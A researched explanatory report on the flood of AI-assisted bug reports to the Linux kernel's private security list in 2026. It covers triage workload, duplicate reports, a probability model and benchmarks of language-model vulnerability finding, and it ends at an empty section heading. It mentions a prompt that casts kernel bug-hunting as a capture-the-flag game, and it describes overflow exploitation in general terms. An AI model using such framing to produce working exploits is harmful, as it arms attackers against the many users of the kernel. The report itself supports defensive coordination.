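# AI-generated bug reports and the Linux kernel security list

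## How the Linux kernel handles bug reports

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware and enforces the permissions that keep one user or program from interfering with another. On 17 May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created the kernel and has final say over its code, wrote that reports of bugs found with AI tools (language models, usually with software that lets them read and run code) had made the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", because different people kept finding the same things with the same tools. The news site LWN quoted the message in *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4*. People use the list to report the flaws most likely to let an attacker take over a machine. Linux runs on Android phones, internet servers and research supercomputers, according to LinuxSecurity, so time lost on the list can affect people who don't work on the kernel.

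### Maintainers, patches and releases

Greg Kroah-Hartman looks after the Linux kernel's stable releases and has worked on its security team since 2005. In *Linux in the Land of LLMs* (2026), he counted 5,221 kernel developers from more than 375 employers in 2025, and 78,209 accepted changes, or about nine an hour around the clock. Nobody follows all of this code. Developers divide it into subsystems, such as networking or memory management, and most subsystems have a maintainer, who is responsible for accepting changes to that part. The MAINTAINERS file in the source code lists these people and the mailing list for each area.

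A patch is a proposed change to the code. Its author emails it to the subsystem's mailing list, where other developers raise objections, and the author answers them or posts a corrected version. Once satisfied, the maintainer adds the patch to his or her own copy of the source code, known as a tree, and later asks Torvalds to pull the contents of that tree into the mainline, the main version of the kernel. Only Torvalds can merge changes into the mainline, but he does not inspect them all. The Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works* gives the example of version 2.6.38, an old release with more than 9,500 patches, of which he chose 112 himself. For the rest he mostly relied on the maintainers, who rely on the maintainers of smaller areas. Kernel developers call this the chain of trust. A bug report is therefore of little use until it reaches the few people who know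 the code in question.

Each new kernel version begins with a "merge window" of about two weeks, when Torvalds accepts new features. He then closes the window and publishes the first release candidate, a test version with the suffix -rc1. After that he accepts little except fixes and publishes another candidate about once a week until the kernel seems stable enough for a final release. The last candidate is usually somewhere from -rc6 to -rc9. The spring of 2026 followed this pattern. Torvalds announced version 7.0 on 12 April (Torvalds, 2026, *Linux 7.0*) and closed the next merge window on 26 April (Torvalds, 2026, *Linux 7.1-rc1*). His complaint about the security list accompanied 7.1-rc4, three weeks later.

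Most people get their kernel from a phone maker or a distribution rather than directly from Torvalds. Distributions, such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, package a kernel with the rest of an operating system. Many of these kernels are based on the stable series, which receive almost nothing but fixes. The Linux kernel documentation's *Everything you ever wanted to know about Linux -stable releases* requires that a patch or an equivalent already be in the mainline. The patch must also be obviously correct and tested, be no longer than 100 lines, and either fix a real bug or just add a device ID. Some series, called "long-term", receive these fixes for years. OpenNET's *Latest Linux kernel releases* (2026) lists updates to five series on 30 November and 1 December, ranging from 5.10.276 to 7.3.7.

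A fix has to enter the mainline first, so anyone can read it before most users can install it, and a capable attacker may work out the flaw from the correction. The kernel developers' main precaution is to leave security fixes unmarked. In *Linux Kernel Security Demystified*, Kroah-Hartman (2023) said that there are one or more such fixes a week, that they look like any other bug fix, and that many are recognized as security fixes only years later. He also reproduced a 2008 exchange in which Torvalds defended the practice, arguing that a "security" label would lead people to think the unlabelled fixes mattered less. The correspondent asked why a developer who knows that a patch closes a security hole should not say so, which is a fair question from anyone who has to decide which updates to install first. Kroah-Hartman advises installing every update, because he considers a system insecure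 if it does not run the latest stable or long-term kernel.

### Public lists and the security list

People ordinarily report Linux kernel bugs in public. According to *Reporting issues* in the kernel documentation, this usually means searching the mailing-list archives for an existing report, then writing to the developers of the affected code and copying a mailing list. Anyone can read the exchange, and others who have encountered the same bug can join in.

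Kernel developers prefer this public route for security reasons as well as for convenience. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, the project's guide for people who find vulnerabilities, argues that a small closed group is less likely to arrive at the best fix because it may overlook legitimate uses of the code and has limited means of testing. Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, points out that several subsystems run automated tests on patches posted to the public lists and hold back a fix until it passes, and that Sashiko, an open-source AI system, also reviews the posted patches. A fix sent privately misses these checks, and its author eventually has to post it to the lists anyway.

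Private reports go to security@kernel.org, an address that dates from 2005. Kroah-Hartman recounts that in January of that year, a user named Steve Bergman asked on the main kernel list how to report a possible vulnerability in code that had no listed maintainer. Bergman wrote that some people seemed to think they should write to Torvalds and, if he did not answer quickly, publish a working attack. Two months later, the developer Chris Wright submitted a patch that added a security contact and a page of instructions.

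The kernel security list is for exceptional cases, and most reports sent to it do not qualify. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, under the November 2026 revision of the reporting guide, a bug qualifies only if it is urgent, puts many users in immediate danger, and gives attackers an easy way to exceed their permissions on a production machine with sound settings.

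A small group of kernel developers, about twenty in late 2024, reads the messages sent to the security list. They mostly triage: they check a report, judge how urgent it is and bring in the right maintainer. Someone the team brings in often enough becomes a member, which saves a step the next time. The team's job has narrowed over the years. Under an older version of the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, reporters wrote to the team first, and its members would help to "develop and release a fix". Reporters now write to the maintainers and copy in the team only in certain cases. Willy Tarreau, the kernel developer behind many of the guide's 2026 revisions, spelled out in an April 2026 patch that the team helps the developers who are working on a fix and does not always write one (Tarreau, 2026).

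Companies keep asking to join the security team or to receive early warning of security fixes. Kroah-Hartman says the team refuses to give early warning because every early-notice list leaks, so anything sent to one should be treated as public. According to LWN's January 2026 item *Kroah-Hartman: Linux kernel security work*, members serve as individuals and may not tell anyone, including their employers, what the list is discussing until the matter is resolved. The same item credits this arrangement with keeping the team independent while its members live under different governments. The project cannot easily add members to handle a flood of mail, because each one could leak information and the people worth adding are experienced maintainers, who already have little time.

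Two other lists, neither run by the kernel project, are easy to confuse with the security list. The first, linux-distros, is a private list for people who ship Linux to users. Its members are security contacts from about twenty distributions, including Debian, Red Hat, SUSE, Ubuntu and Amazon's version of Linux, and it gives them a short time to prepare updates before a vulnerability becomes public. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, which sets the rules, requires anyone with a kernel bug to notify the kernel security team first and to wait for the fix before writing to linux-distros. The second, oss-security, is for vulnerabilities that are already public or about to be. Anybody can subscribe or read its archives, and it covers open-source software in general, as the draft guide *Reporting security bugs* explains.

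The kernel security team keeps its discussions confidential permanently, even after the fix is released. Anyone who reports a bug to linux-distros, however, must post about it on oss-security once the embargo ends, with enough detail for people outside the list to fix the problem too.

### One bug on both routes

Suppose a webcam driver lets a program name the camera. The driver sets aside 32 bytes of memory for the name but never checks the name's length. If a program supplies a 40-byte name, the extra eight bytes overwrite the adjacent memory, and the machine crashes.

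The person who notices this writes a ten-line program that sets a 40-byte name, runs it, and saves the crash message. The program is a reproducer, meaning code or steps that trigger the bug so that others can confirm it and later check that a fix works. An exploit also triggers the bug, but it would choose the eight extra bytes to give an ordinary user administrator privileges instead of crashing the machine. Many reproducers are never developed into exploits.

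Suppose first that only an administrator can name the camera. An administrator already controls the machine and gains nothing from the bug, so this is an ordinary bug, and the work on it is public from the first email. The finder emails the driver's maintainer, copies the mailing list, and includes the exact kernel version and the reproducer. Somebody posts a patch that checks the length. Reviewers comment, the maintainer accepts the patch, Torvalds pulls it in time for the next release candidate, and the stable team copies it into the older series.

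Now suppose that any user can name the camera and the driver is active on millions of laptops. The finder privately sends the maintainer the reproducer and any exploit, copying in the security team. They agree on a fix. If distributors need time to test it and prepare a large rollout, the finder or a distributor can ask for an embargo, an agreed period of secrecy about the vulnerability. The finder writes to linux-distros only at this point. On the kernel's side, the embargo normally lasts a few days at most. When it ends, the fix goes into the mainline and the stable series, with a description that mentions the missing length check but not how to exploit it. The finder posts an account on oss-security and may withhold the exploit for a while longer.

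The finder can also ask for a CVE, a public identifier that distributors, customers and security scanners can all use to refer to the same vulnerability. The kernel project assigns its own CVEs through a team separate from the security team. The Linux kernel documentation does not require a CVE for a report or a fix.

If the finder had used an AI tool to identify the bug, the current rules would combine the two routes. The fix and its description would go to the public list, while the full report and the reproducer would go privately to the maintainers, as Pogorelec describes. Torvalds favored a similar split before such tools existed, writing in the 2008 exchange that he liked people to send a fix to him and the public list, and then an example exploit privately in the very next email.

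### Fuzzers and other forerunners

Automated tools were finding many kernel bugs long before language models could. Static analysis tools examine source code without running it and flag patterns that tend to cause bugs, such as a copy with no length check. Fuzzers run the code and feed it huge numbers of partly random inputs until something breaks. Syzbot, a Google service that uses the best-known kernel fuzzer, has tested the kernel continuously since 2017 and emails the crashes it finds to the public lists.

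Before the AI rules of May 2026, the Linux kernel documentation's guide *Security bugs* already let people publicly report bugs they had found with a "widely available automated vulnerability scanning tool that can be repeated by anyone". The reasoning was that an attacker could run the same tool. A later version of the guide adds AI-based tools to the same sentence.

A language model's output differs from that of these earlier tools. A fuzzer produces a crash that has already happened, and a static analyser typically produces a line number and a warning. A language model can follow the logic of unfamiliar code, write a fluent argument that an attacker could abuse it, and often write a reproducer and a fix as well. Someone with little knowledge of the kernel can send the result, and a maintainer then has to work out whether the argument holds. The report often describes a real bug, and Kroah-Hartman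 wrote in 2026 that the security reports and fixes from these models are real. But Tarreau (2026), in a patch titled *Documentation*, observed in April that automated tools were increasing the number of security reports even though most of them described regular bugs.

The reports also come from different senders now. Syzbot is a single service that groups similar crashes and keeps a public record of its reports, so a developer can look up whether a crash is already known. People who use language models to look for kernel bugs mostly work separately, and when they write to a private list, none of them can see what the others have sent.

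## What Torvalds said in May 2026 and how the reports had grown

Torvalds (2026) announced 7.1-rc4 on the afternoon of Sunday 17 May 2026, in a message titled *Linux 7.1-rc4*. He began with routine news, noting that drivers made up about half of the week's changes, with graphics drivers in the lead, and calling the amount of change the "new normal". He then pointed out some documentation updates, including new instructions for people who look for bugs with AI tools, and spent the rest of the message explaining why the project needed them.

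### The message of 17 May

Torvalds complained first about duplicate reports, meaning reports of bugs that others had already reported or fixed. In the full text on GamingOnLinux, he blamed a "continued flood of AI reports" for "enormous duplication". He said people on the security list were spending their time either forwarding reports to the right maintainers or replying that a bug "was already fixed a week/month ago" and pointing to the public discussion.

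Suppose ten people use AI tools to find the missing length check in the webcam driver from the earlier example. The first report leads to a fix. The other nine arrive over the following month, each with a different title and a different account of what an attacker could do. Someone on the list has to read each one closely enough to recognize the same bug, find the public thread where developers discussed the fix, and reply. None of these replies improves the kernel, and Torvalds called this work "entirely pointless churn".

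Torvalds also wrote that bugs found with AI tools are "pretty much by definition not secret", so handling them on a private list wastes everyone's time. He added that it makes duplication worse because the reporters "can't even see each other's reports". This is true of bugs still waiting for a fix on the private list, but it is less convincing for bugs that developers had fixed a month earlier. The discussion of those fixes was already public, and the reporters either had not looked for it or had not recognized their bug in it. Making reports public therefore helps only if people search before reporting.

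"AI tools are great, but only if they actually help," Torvalds wrote, and he objected to their causing "unnecessary pain and pointless make-believe work". He said that anyone who finds a bug with these tools should assume that somebody else has found it too. He wanted people who hoped to be useful to read the documentation, write a patch and "add some real value on *top* of what the AI did", rather than send in a random report "with no real understanding" and then disappear.

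A patch is useful even when the report is a duplicate, because a maintainer may prefer it to the one already under discussion. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* cites Kroah-Hartman as someone who already worked this way. He runs a bug-finding system he calls "Clanker T1000" on a desktop computer, writes the fix, takes responsibility for it and submits it publicly. But Kroah-Hartman has maintained kernel code for decades, and most of the people Torvalds was addressing have not. A reader named tuubi, commenting under the GamingOnLinux article, expected most of them to ask the AI tool for a patch too and send it in without understanding the problem or the code. A maintainer would then have to check the patch as well as the report. The request for patches therefore relies on reporters understanding the problem and the code, which is much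 harder to enforce.

### From false reports to real ones

A year earlier, reports produced with language models had mostly been a nuisance. In a 2025 LWN *Quote of the week*, Kroah-Hartman announced that it had been "0 days" since the kernel security team last received an "AI-hallucinated" report. He said the team received about one a week on average, which he thought was probably not bad compared with other projects.

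In a similar post, under the name gregkh, he said he was seeing several such reports a week. The latest was completely false because the tool had misread code written in C, the kernel's main programming language. He asked why people thought a language model could do better than a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. He also asked why they had not tested their proposed changes.

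One person who replied suggested that people sent the reports so they could put a kernel contribution on their CVs. Another thought that many of the senders sincerely believed in the tools and saw themselves as messengers, so it never occurred to them to check the results. Kroah-Hartman doubted that anyone could become famous this way. He wrote that the project was assigning 13 CVEs a day and that anyone who fixed a real kernel bug could easily get one.

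By March 2026 Kroah-Hartman was saying that the reports had improved. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes him from an interview with the journalist Steven J. Vaughan-Nichols. Kroah-Hartman said that months earlier the team had been getting "AI slop", reports that were obviously wrong or of low quality. "It was kind of funny," he said. "It didn't really worry us." Then, about a month before the interview, "the world switched", and the reports became good and real. He said the same was true of all open-source projects, but in the quoted passage he does not say what caused the change.

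People outside the kernel project had noticed it too. In an online thread, hanno (2026) had been skeptical of the many bugs Anthropic had found in Firefox with AI, because a team of top security people with unlimited money could have found plenty without it. But hanno was now seeing similar results everywhere and running out of reasons to doubt that the tools had become very good at finding vulnerabilities. Kroah-Hartman replied that the change was real, and he linked to his interview, which *The Register* had published that day, 26 March. Another participant agreed and said that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was receiving many accurate reports from people using AI tools. If curl had the same experience, a cause specific to the kernel, such as a few unusually active reporters, is unlikely.

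### Tarreau's figures

The best-known numbers come from a March 2026 comment on LWN by Tarreau, a longtime maintainer of stable kernels and the creator of HAProxy, a program that spreads network traffic across servers. LWN's *Significant raise of kernel security vulnerability reports* records his estimates for three periods, which the table converts to weekly rates.

| Period | Tarreau's estimate | Reports per week | Compared with the earliest rate |
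|---|---|---|---|
| About two years earlier | 2 to 3 a week | 2 to 3 | – |
| The following year or so | Probably 10 a week | 10 | 3 to 5 times |
| From the beginning of 2026 | 5 to 10 a day | 35 to 70 | 12 to 35 times |

The range in the last row is wide because its low end divides the lowest new figure by the highest old one (35 divided by 3), and its high end divides the highest new figure by the lowest old one (70 divided by 2). Tarreau also said that Tuesdays and Fridays seemed the worst. If he meant only working days, 5 to 10 reports a day would be 25 to 50 a week, or about 8 to 25 times the earliest rate. At any of these rates, the list was receiving as many reports within about six weeks as it had once received in a year.

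According to Tarreau, the first increase, from 2 or 3 reports a week to about 10, was entirely AI slop. During the second increase, most of the reports were correct, and there were so many that the team had to bring in more maintainers to help. The longer quotation on Willison's blog adds that the team was now seeing duplicates every day, "something that never happened before", in which two people found the same bug using possibly slightly different tools.

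On 30 April, Kroah-Hartman told the oss-security list that different groups were reporting the same kernel bug within the few days it took to merge a fix (Greg KH, 2026). Faster fixes alone would therefore not have prevented these duplicates.

These figures are one insider's estimates, which Tarreau qualified with "maybe" and "probably". Outsiders cannot check them because the list is private. He didn't say whether the 5 to 10 reports a day included duplicates. If they did, the number of separate bugs grew by less than the number of reports. His middle figure is hard to reconcile with Kroah-Hartman's. An increase from 2 or 3 reports a week to 10, all of it slop, means seven or eight bad reports a week, whereas Kroah-Hartman counted about one and then "multiple". They may have been describing different months of 2025, or Kroah-Hartman may have counted only the reports in which the tool had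 invented the bug. The disagreement hardly affects the comparison with the later rate, since even 10 reports a week is far below the 35 that 5 a day adds up to.

No newer count seems to have replaced Tarreau's, and TechSpot (2026) was still using his figures in September. Kernel developers have since described the trend without giving numbers. In *LLMs and the kernel security process*, the summary of a talk for a networking conference in July, Kroah-Hartman (2026) said that the networking subsystem was the worst affected by the flood of reports, and he put the word "security" in quotation marks when describing them. On 22 July, in another message to oss-security, Greg KH (2026) wrote that the number of issues people found with language models was "only on the rise". His slides for another talk that summer, with the same title, list funding for a full-time developer to help with the security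 list as one of the ways the team had adapted. The funding suggests that the load had not gone away, but it doesn't show how large the load was.

### Why correct reports were harder to handle

The list seems to have become unmanageable because of correct reports more than false ones. In 2025 slop had at least tripled the number of reports, but Kroah-Hartman says it didn't really worry the team. Tarreau said the team needed more maintainers because most of the reports were correct. Correct reports do create more work, but the number of reports rose at about the same time as their quality, so 50 false reports a week might have been a serious problem too.

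A correct report takes more work than a false one, which developers can dismiss once they read the code and see that the claim is wrong, or run the reproducer and nothing happens. After confirming a bug, someone has to establish which versions have it and how easily an attacker could use it, find the maintainer, and check whether a fix already exists. If not, developers have to write one, review it and copy it into the older stable series. A correct report that duplicates an earlier one is especially wasteful, because it passes every check until someone looks for an existing fix.

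The change also made it riskier to dismiss a report because it sounded AI-written. Doing so was reasonable when nearly all such reports were wrong, but once most were right, it could leave a real vulnerability unfixed.

The security team had about twenty members in late 2024. If they shared five to ten reports a day equally, each would get one every two to four days. But members also maintain other parts of the kernel, and a single report can take anywhere from a few minutes to several days of correspondence. The maintainers who receive the forwarded reports don't share the load equally either, as the networking developers found.

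Tarreau's own documentation patches, sent on 3 May, complicate the claim that most reports were correct. He wrote that a significant fraction of the reports came from code reviews done with AI tools, and that these were overloading maintainers, who sometimes had to ignore them because of "their poor quality or accuracy". Most of the reports described ordinary bugs, as he had already observed in April.

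The two accounts are compatible if "correct" means only that the bug exists. An AI-generated report of the missing length check is right about the bug, but it belongs on the public list if only an administrator can name the webcam. It may also run to several pages and describe attacks that could never happen. Tarreau's figures therefore do not show that the kernel suddenly had 35 to 70 new security holes a week.

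According to Pogorelec, the November 2026 version of the guide still says that most of what reaches the list is ordinary bugs, sent by people who don't know the kernel's threat model (the project's statement of which attackers the kernel defends against). The guide gives no percentage, and the sentence could have stayed in after the facts changed, so this is only weak evidence that the mix of reports remained the same.

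### The conversation in Minneapolis

Three days after his message, Torvalds discussed AI tools on stage with Dirk Hohndel, listed in the program as the founder of DH Consulting (Open Source Summit North America, 2026). The summit was scheduled for 18 to 20 May in Minneapolis (Linux Foundation, 2026). In *Dirk and Linus discuss AI and kernel development*, Brockmeier (2026) writes that this was their 30th such conversation and mentions Torvalds's "complicated relationship with AI tooling" among the topics.

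When Hohndel asked how the kernel was doing, Torvalds said that he used to answer that everything was working fine, but "about half a year ago, things changed." Developers had made about 20% more changes in each of the last two releases. He had first supposed that companies were hurrying to get their code into version 7.0 because of the round number, as had happened with 6.0. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt*, quoting ZDNet, reports that he now attributed the increase to AI tools, which "actually got good enough for a lot of people", and that development had picked up on nearly all fronts. The same improvement in the tools had filled the security list, and it was also helping people write code.

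Torvalds placed the change about half a year before May 2026, or around November 2025. Tarreau dated the jump in reports to the beginning of 2026, and Kroah-Hartman dated the improvement in their quality to about late February. All three were describing different things from memory. It is plausible that developers who used the tools every day noticed the difference first and that outsiders began sending good bug reports a little later, but three rough dates are not enough to establish that order.

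Torvalds also told the audience that the bugs people were finding with AI were "short-term pain" with long-term benefits. Once someone finds a bug, developers can remove it, and nobody will have to report it again. His remark fits with his message of 17 May, in which he praised the tools but complained about how people used them.

How long the surge in reports lasts depends on whether developers are working through a limited stock of old bugs, as Tarreau hoped. *Significant raise of reports* (rgmoore, 2026) quotes an LWN comment in which he suspected that people were now reporting bugs faster than developers were writing new ones, which would mean the total was falling. In reply, rgmoore agreed but added that developers would have to examine new code just as closely before merging it, or they would keep adding to the stock. Nobody knows how large that stock is. A better model may find bugs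 that the current ones miss, so the reports could continue even if developers stopped introducing new bugs.

TechSpot reports that by September maintainers had removed a batch of old drivers and the whole subsystem for ISDN, an old technology for sending data over telephone lines. The removed code contained dozens of known vulnerabilities, and nobody will have to sort reports about it again. TechSpot puts the kernel's source code at around 40 million lines and expects thousands more vulnerabilities to turn up in it.

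Kernel developers have given different estimates of how long this will take. Kroah-Hartman wrote in July that it would be "a very long 18 months at the least". Tarreau predicted "a huge mess that might last for a few years", after which he expected software to be about as reliable as it was before 2000, when companies shipped programs on disks and had to test them thoroughly because they could not easily correct them afterwards.

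In November 2026 Torvalds wondered whether the number of patches going into the kernel had peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). That number can fall while the number of reports on the private list stays high.

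## Why people using AI tools report the same bugs

Duplicate reports reach the kernel's security list in two ways. Several people may find a bug at about the same time, before anyone has published a fix, or one person may find a bug that developers have already fixed in newer code. Torvalds complained about both in May 2026. The two problems have partly different causes, and a remedy for simultaneous discoveries won't stop people from scanning old code.

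### The causes

Everyone who looks for bugs in the kernel searches the same public source code, and many people choose the same few directories, so they often find the same bugs. The code is so long that people who each picked a file at random would seldom pick the same one. The networking subsystem, which Kroah-Hartman named as the worst affected, is an obvious place to look for security holes because it handles data from untrusted sources.

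Most of these people also use one of a small number of language models. The models have learned from much of the same public code and writing, and people ask them similar questions. In his slides, Kroah-Hartman shows a complete command for finding a vulnerability. In the prompt, the user tells the model that it is playing in a CTF ("capture the flag", a hacking contest) and asks it to find a vulnerability and write a report on "the most serious one". Writing this prompt requires no knowledge of the kernel, so thousands of people could write something similar. Asking for only the most serious bug also makes duplicates more likely, because if several people's models find the same five bugs, those people will probably report the same one.

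Kernel developers also make people's searches more alike by sharing good methods. The same slides link to a public collection of prompts for reviewing kernel code, and the Linux kernel documentation refers reporters to kres, a program that guides a language model through the work. People who follow this advice should also send better reports.

Searching for bugs with AI is cheap enough for people with no particular stake in the kernel to try it. Kroah-Hartman's slides describe a case study in which "someone" ran a language model on 200 targets for three days, with 11 sessions at once, and paid $10,000 for model use. The search produced 108 verified critical findings, so the model cost $50 per target and about $93 per finding. If the sessions ran around the clock, each target took about four hours. Kroah-Hartman doesn't name the targets or say who verified the findings, and the $10,000 doesn't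 include the time people spent checking them.

APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026) gives a similar estimate, in which one investigation of a moderately sized codebase uses roughly 10 million tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill) and costs about $150 with Anthropic's Opus model or $30 with its Sonnet model. Investigating the whole kernel would cost far more, which gives people another reason to choose one part of it.

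Some people doubt that cheap searches make duplicates likely. Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for OpenStack, a set of programs for running cloud services. On 28 April, he told the oss-security list in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) that he was tempted to treat any bug found with a language model as "trivially discoverable by others". The next day he passed on an objection from colleagues, who argued that public language models are slow and expensive, so the claim amounts to saying that anyone can find any vulnerability with enough time and money. At $93 a finding, the objection is weak for easy bugs, but it is stronger for a bug that a model finds only once in hundreds of attempts.

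New models may also prompt many people to start searching at once. Kroah-Hartman said in March that nobody seemed to know why the reports had improved so suddenly. AI Beat (2026) relays his two guesses, that many tools had become much better or that people had started saying, "Hey, let's start looking at this." Both could be true, since a better model gives people a reason to look. It also lets everyone find bugs that earlier models missed, starting on the day it is released. This would explain simultaneous reports well, but nobody has published the dates the reports arrived, so outsiders cannot check whether reports increase after each release.

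People who find the same bug can't see each other's reports on the private list, as Torvalds complained. They may not recognize the published fix either, because developers don't label security fixes. Someone who searches the public archives for a vulnerability in the webcam driver may pass over a patch that mentions only a length check.

Other duplicates come from people who scan old code. Someone who downloads last month's release can find a bug weeks after developers fixed it in the mainline. The security team writes in the Linux kernel documentation that "a significant part" of reports are for bugs that already have a fix. It refuses to process reports that give the version only as "latest mainline", because that refers to a different version every week. It also tells people to check at least that the code hasn't changed since the version they scanned.

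Stanley also suspected a leak through the models. Companies may train new models on what their users type, and one person's confidential report could then help a model find the same bug for somebody else. Dahlman (2026) replied in the same thread that training takes much longer than 14 days, the longest embargo that the lists allow. Stanley later estimated that new material takes about six months to reach a public model. A leak of this kind can't explain reports that arrive days apart.

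### The chance that someone else finds the same bug

A short calculation shows how easily duplicates arise. Suppose that N people search the kernel and that each has the same probability p of finding a particular bug, whatever the others do. One of them finds it. Each of the other N − 1 people misses it with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^(N − 1). The probability that at least one other person finds it is therefore:

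1 − (1 − p)^(N − 1)

The expected number of other finders is p(N − 1).

| Each person's chance of finding the bug | 20 people search | 200 people search | 2,000 people search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (p = 0.001) | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% (p = 0.01) | 17% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 5% (p = 0.05) | 62% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If 200 people search the kernel and each has a probability p = 0.05 of finding a particular bug, someone who finds it can expect about ten others to find it too. A tool that misses the bug 19 times out of 20 can therefore seem unreliable to the person running it and still fill the list with duplicates. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows how many people search the kernel or what p is for any real bug.

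People stop finding a bug once the fix is in the code they scan, so N should include only those who search before then. Suppose p is again 0.05 and 200 people search at an even rate over a year. If the fix reaches their copies of the code within a week, about four others search before it arrives, and the chance of a duplicate is 19%. If it takes a month, about 17 do, and the chance rises to 58%. If all 200 search in the week after a new model comes out, a duplicate is almost certain however quickly developers work.

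Slow fixes lead to more duplicates because, if a backlog of unfixed bugs builds up, more people have time to find each one. In iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, Dahlman says that language models have made bugs much easier to find and report, but have not made them easier to fix by as much.

The security team says that AI-found bugs surface "simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". If ten other people's reports of a bug were spread evenly over a year, the chance of any arriving on the same day as the first report would be under 3%. Frequent same-day reports mean either that people search in bursts or that far more than ten people find each bug.

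### Why one person's results vary while many people's coincide

The calculation unrealistically treats each search as independent. People who use the same model and prompt tend to find and miss the same bugs, which makes duplicates more likely. Duplicates are less likely when people divide the kernel among themselves, because someone who reads only filesystem code will never find the webcam bug. The calculation also uses the same value of p for every bug, although some bugs are much easier to find than others.

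Those differences explain how strangers can keep reporting the same bugs even though a language model often gives different results when someone runs it twice on the same code.

Suppose some code contains ten easy bugs, which a search has a 50% chance of finding, and 90 hard ones, which it has a 1% chance of finding. On average, a search finds about six bugs, five of them easy. Two searches have only two or three bugs in common, so more than half of each list is missing from the other. But when 200 people search, about 100 of them find each easy bug, while only about two find each hard one. Most of their reports are therefore about the same ten bugs, even though each search finds a different half of them.

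In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in real software. They took 20 open-source projects as they stood at the start of 2025, collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months, and had language models search the old code. Across ten runs of GPT-5.6 Luna with the same instructions, on average 57% of one run's findings appeared in another run. Across five runs of Muse Spark 1.3, the figure was 63%.

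A bug that is easy for one model to find is usually easy for others, so switching to another company's model does little to prevent duplicate reports. In the same study, other models found 87% of the bugs that Luna found in all nine of the runs compared, but only 5% of the bugs it missed in all nine. If the bugs Luna found every time had been no easier than others of the same types, the other models would have found only 12 to 17% of them.

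Paina and colleagues also tested the assumption of a single p. If every finding were equally likely, Luna's ten runs would have turned up nearly all of the possible findings, 7,472 of an estimated 7,577. But the last five runs added 1,783 new ones. The data fitted a different model, with a stable core of findings that recur in most runs and an endless supply of rare ones. In this model, the expected share of one run's findings that recur in another is (1 − σ)/(1 + c). A larger σ means more rare findings, and a larger c means less overlap between runs. The fitted values for Luna, σ = 0.287 and c = 0.254, give 57%, which matches the observed figure. Real code cannot contain endless bugs, so if new findings did keep coming, more and more of them would have to be false positives.

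Comparing Luna's runs with the maintainers' own fixes may help explain why duplicates seemed new to the kernel team in 2026. Among bugs of the same type, the runs overlapped with one another a median of 6.3 times as much as with the bugs that maintainers had fixed. Someone using an AI tool is therefore more likely to find the same bug as another AI user than one that maintainers would have fixed anyway.

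These results may not apply exactly to the kernel. The 20 projects are written in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, which prevent memory errors like the one in the webcam driver. None has more than 200,000 lines of code. Every run also received the same groups of files and the same background notes. People working separately would divide the code in different ways, which should reduce the overlap.

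Another experiment, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), tested whether ten inexpensive models could find 95 vulnerabilities that the researchers' company, AISLE, had already found with its own AI tool. Each model made four attempts, and the best model found 65. When the models also received a short briefing on the code, every model found the same 21 bugs, and none found 11 others. The models had more trouble with the 45 bugs in C, the language most of the kernel is written in. The median model found 31% of those, and nine of the 11 bugs that every model missed were in C.

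Single attempts were unreliable here too. When a model found a bug, it missed the same bug in at least one of its four attempts 62% of the time. But the attempts agreed more than independent ones would, so repeated runs of the same model are not the independent chances that the formula assumes. One attempt by each of four leading models found 68 bugs on average, compared with 65 for four attempts by the best model.

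This experiment is well suited to studying duplicate reports because it tests whether one AI tool will find bugs that another has already found. It probably overstates how likely that is. Simecek and colleagues told the models which files to examine, whereas someone searching the kernel has to choose. The bugs were also public, so they may have been in the models' training data, and AISLE sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities.

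Harder bugs gave a different result. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) covers six vulnerabilities linked to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company first gave only to selected partners. Even with the right file for each bug, GPT-5.5 found two of them, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Six bugs are too few to establish a rate, but the result suggests that duplicates are most common among bugs that widely available models can find, and that someone with a stronger model may be the only person to find a bug for a while.

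### What maintainers have seen

The evidence on how often people send the kernel the same bug comes mainly from maintainers, and these experiments did not measure it. Clemens Lang wrote in the April thread that multiple independent groups using language models were finding the same issues during the embargo period. Kroah-Hartman, posting as Greg KH, was replying to Lang when he made his remark about duplicates within days. Tarreau had already said, in the comment Willison quoted, that duplicates were happening daily.

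On 20 May, Coopersmith (2026) added to the thread that maintainers of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, three DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses, were dealing with similar floods of reports and seemed to agree with Stanley. iTnews also reported that parallel discovery led to the early disclosure of a Linux flaw that could give a local user extra privileges. Because several projects describe similar problems, the way the kernel runs its list is unlikely to be the only cause of the duplicates.

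The one clear dissent came from a contributor called ROI AI (2026), who wrote in the thread on 24 May that Stanley had not called any of its dozen reports to OpenStack invalid or duplicate. It added, "I believe people are overclaiming this." But if one report in ten were a duplicate, a person would still have about a 28% chance of sending 12 without any. At one in five, the chance would be about 7%. ROI AI's experience is evidence against a very high rate at OpenStack, but it is consistent with a rate of 10%, and the kernel may attract more people looking for bugs. ROI AI also considered duplicates a useful sign of which bugs to fix first, which makes sense because an attacker is more likely to find a bug that several other people have found.

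The maintainers' accounts are also imperfect evidence of how common duplicates are, because duplicates are annoying and easier to remember than reports of new bugs, which are ordinary work. Words such as "systematically" and "often" in the security team's statement do not give a rate.

### Rediscovery before language models

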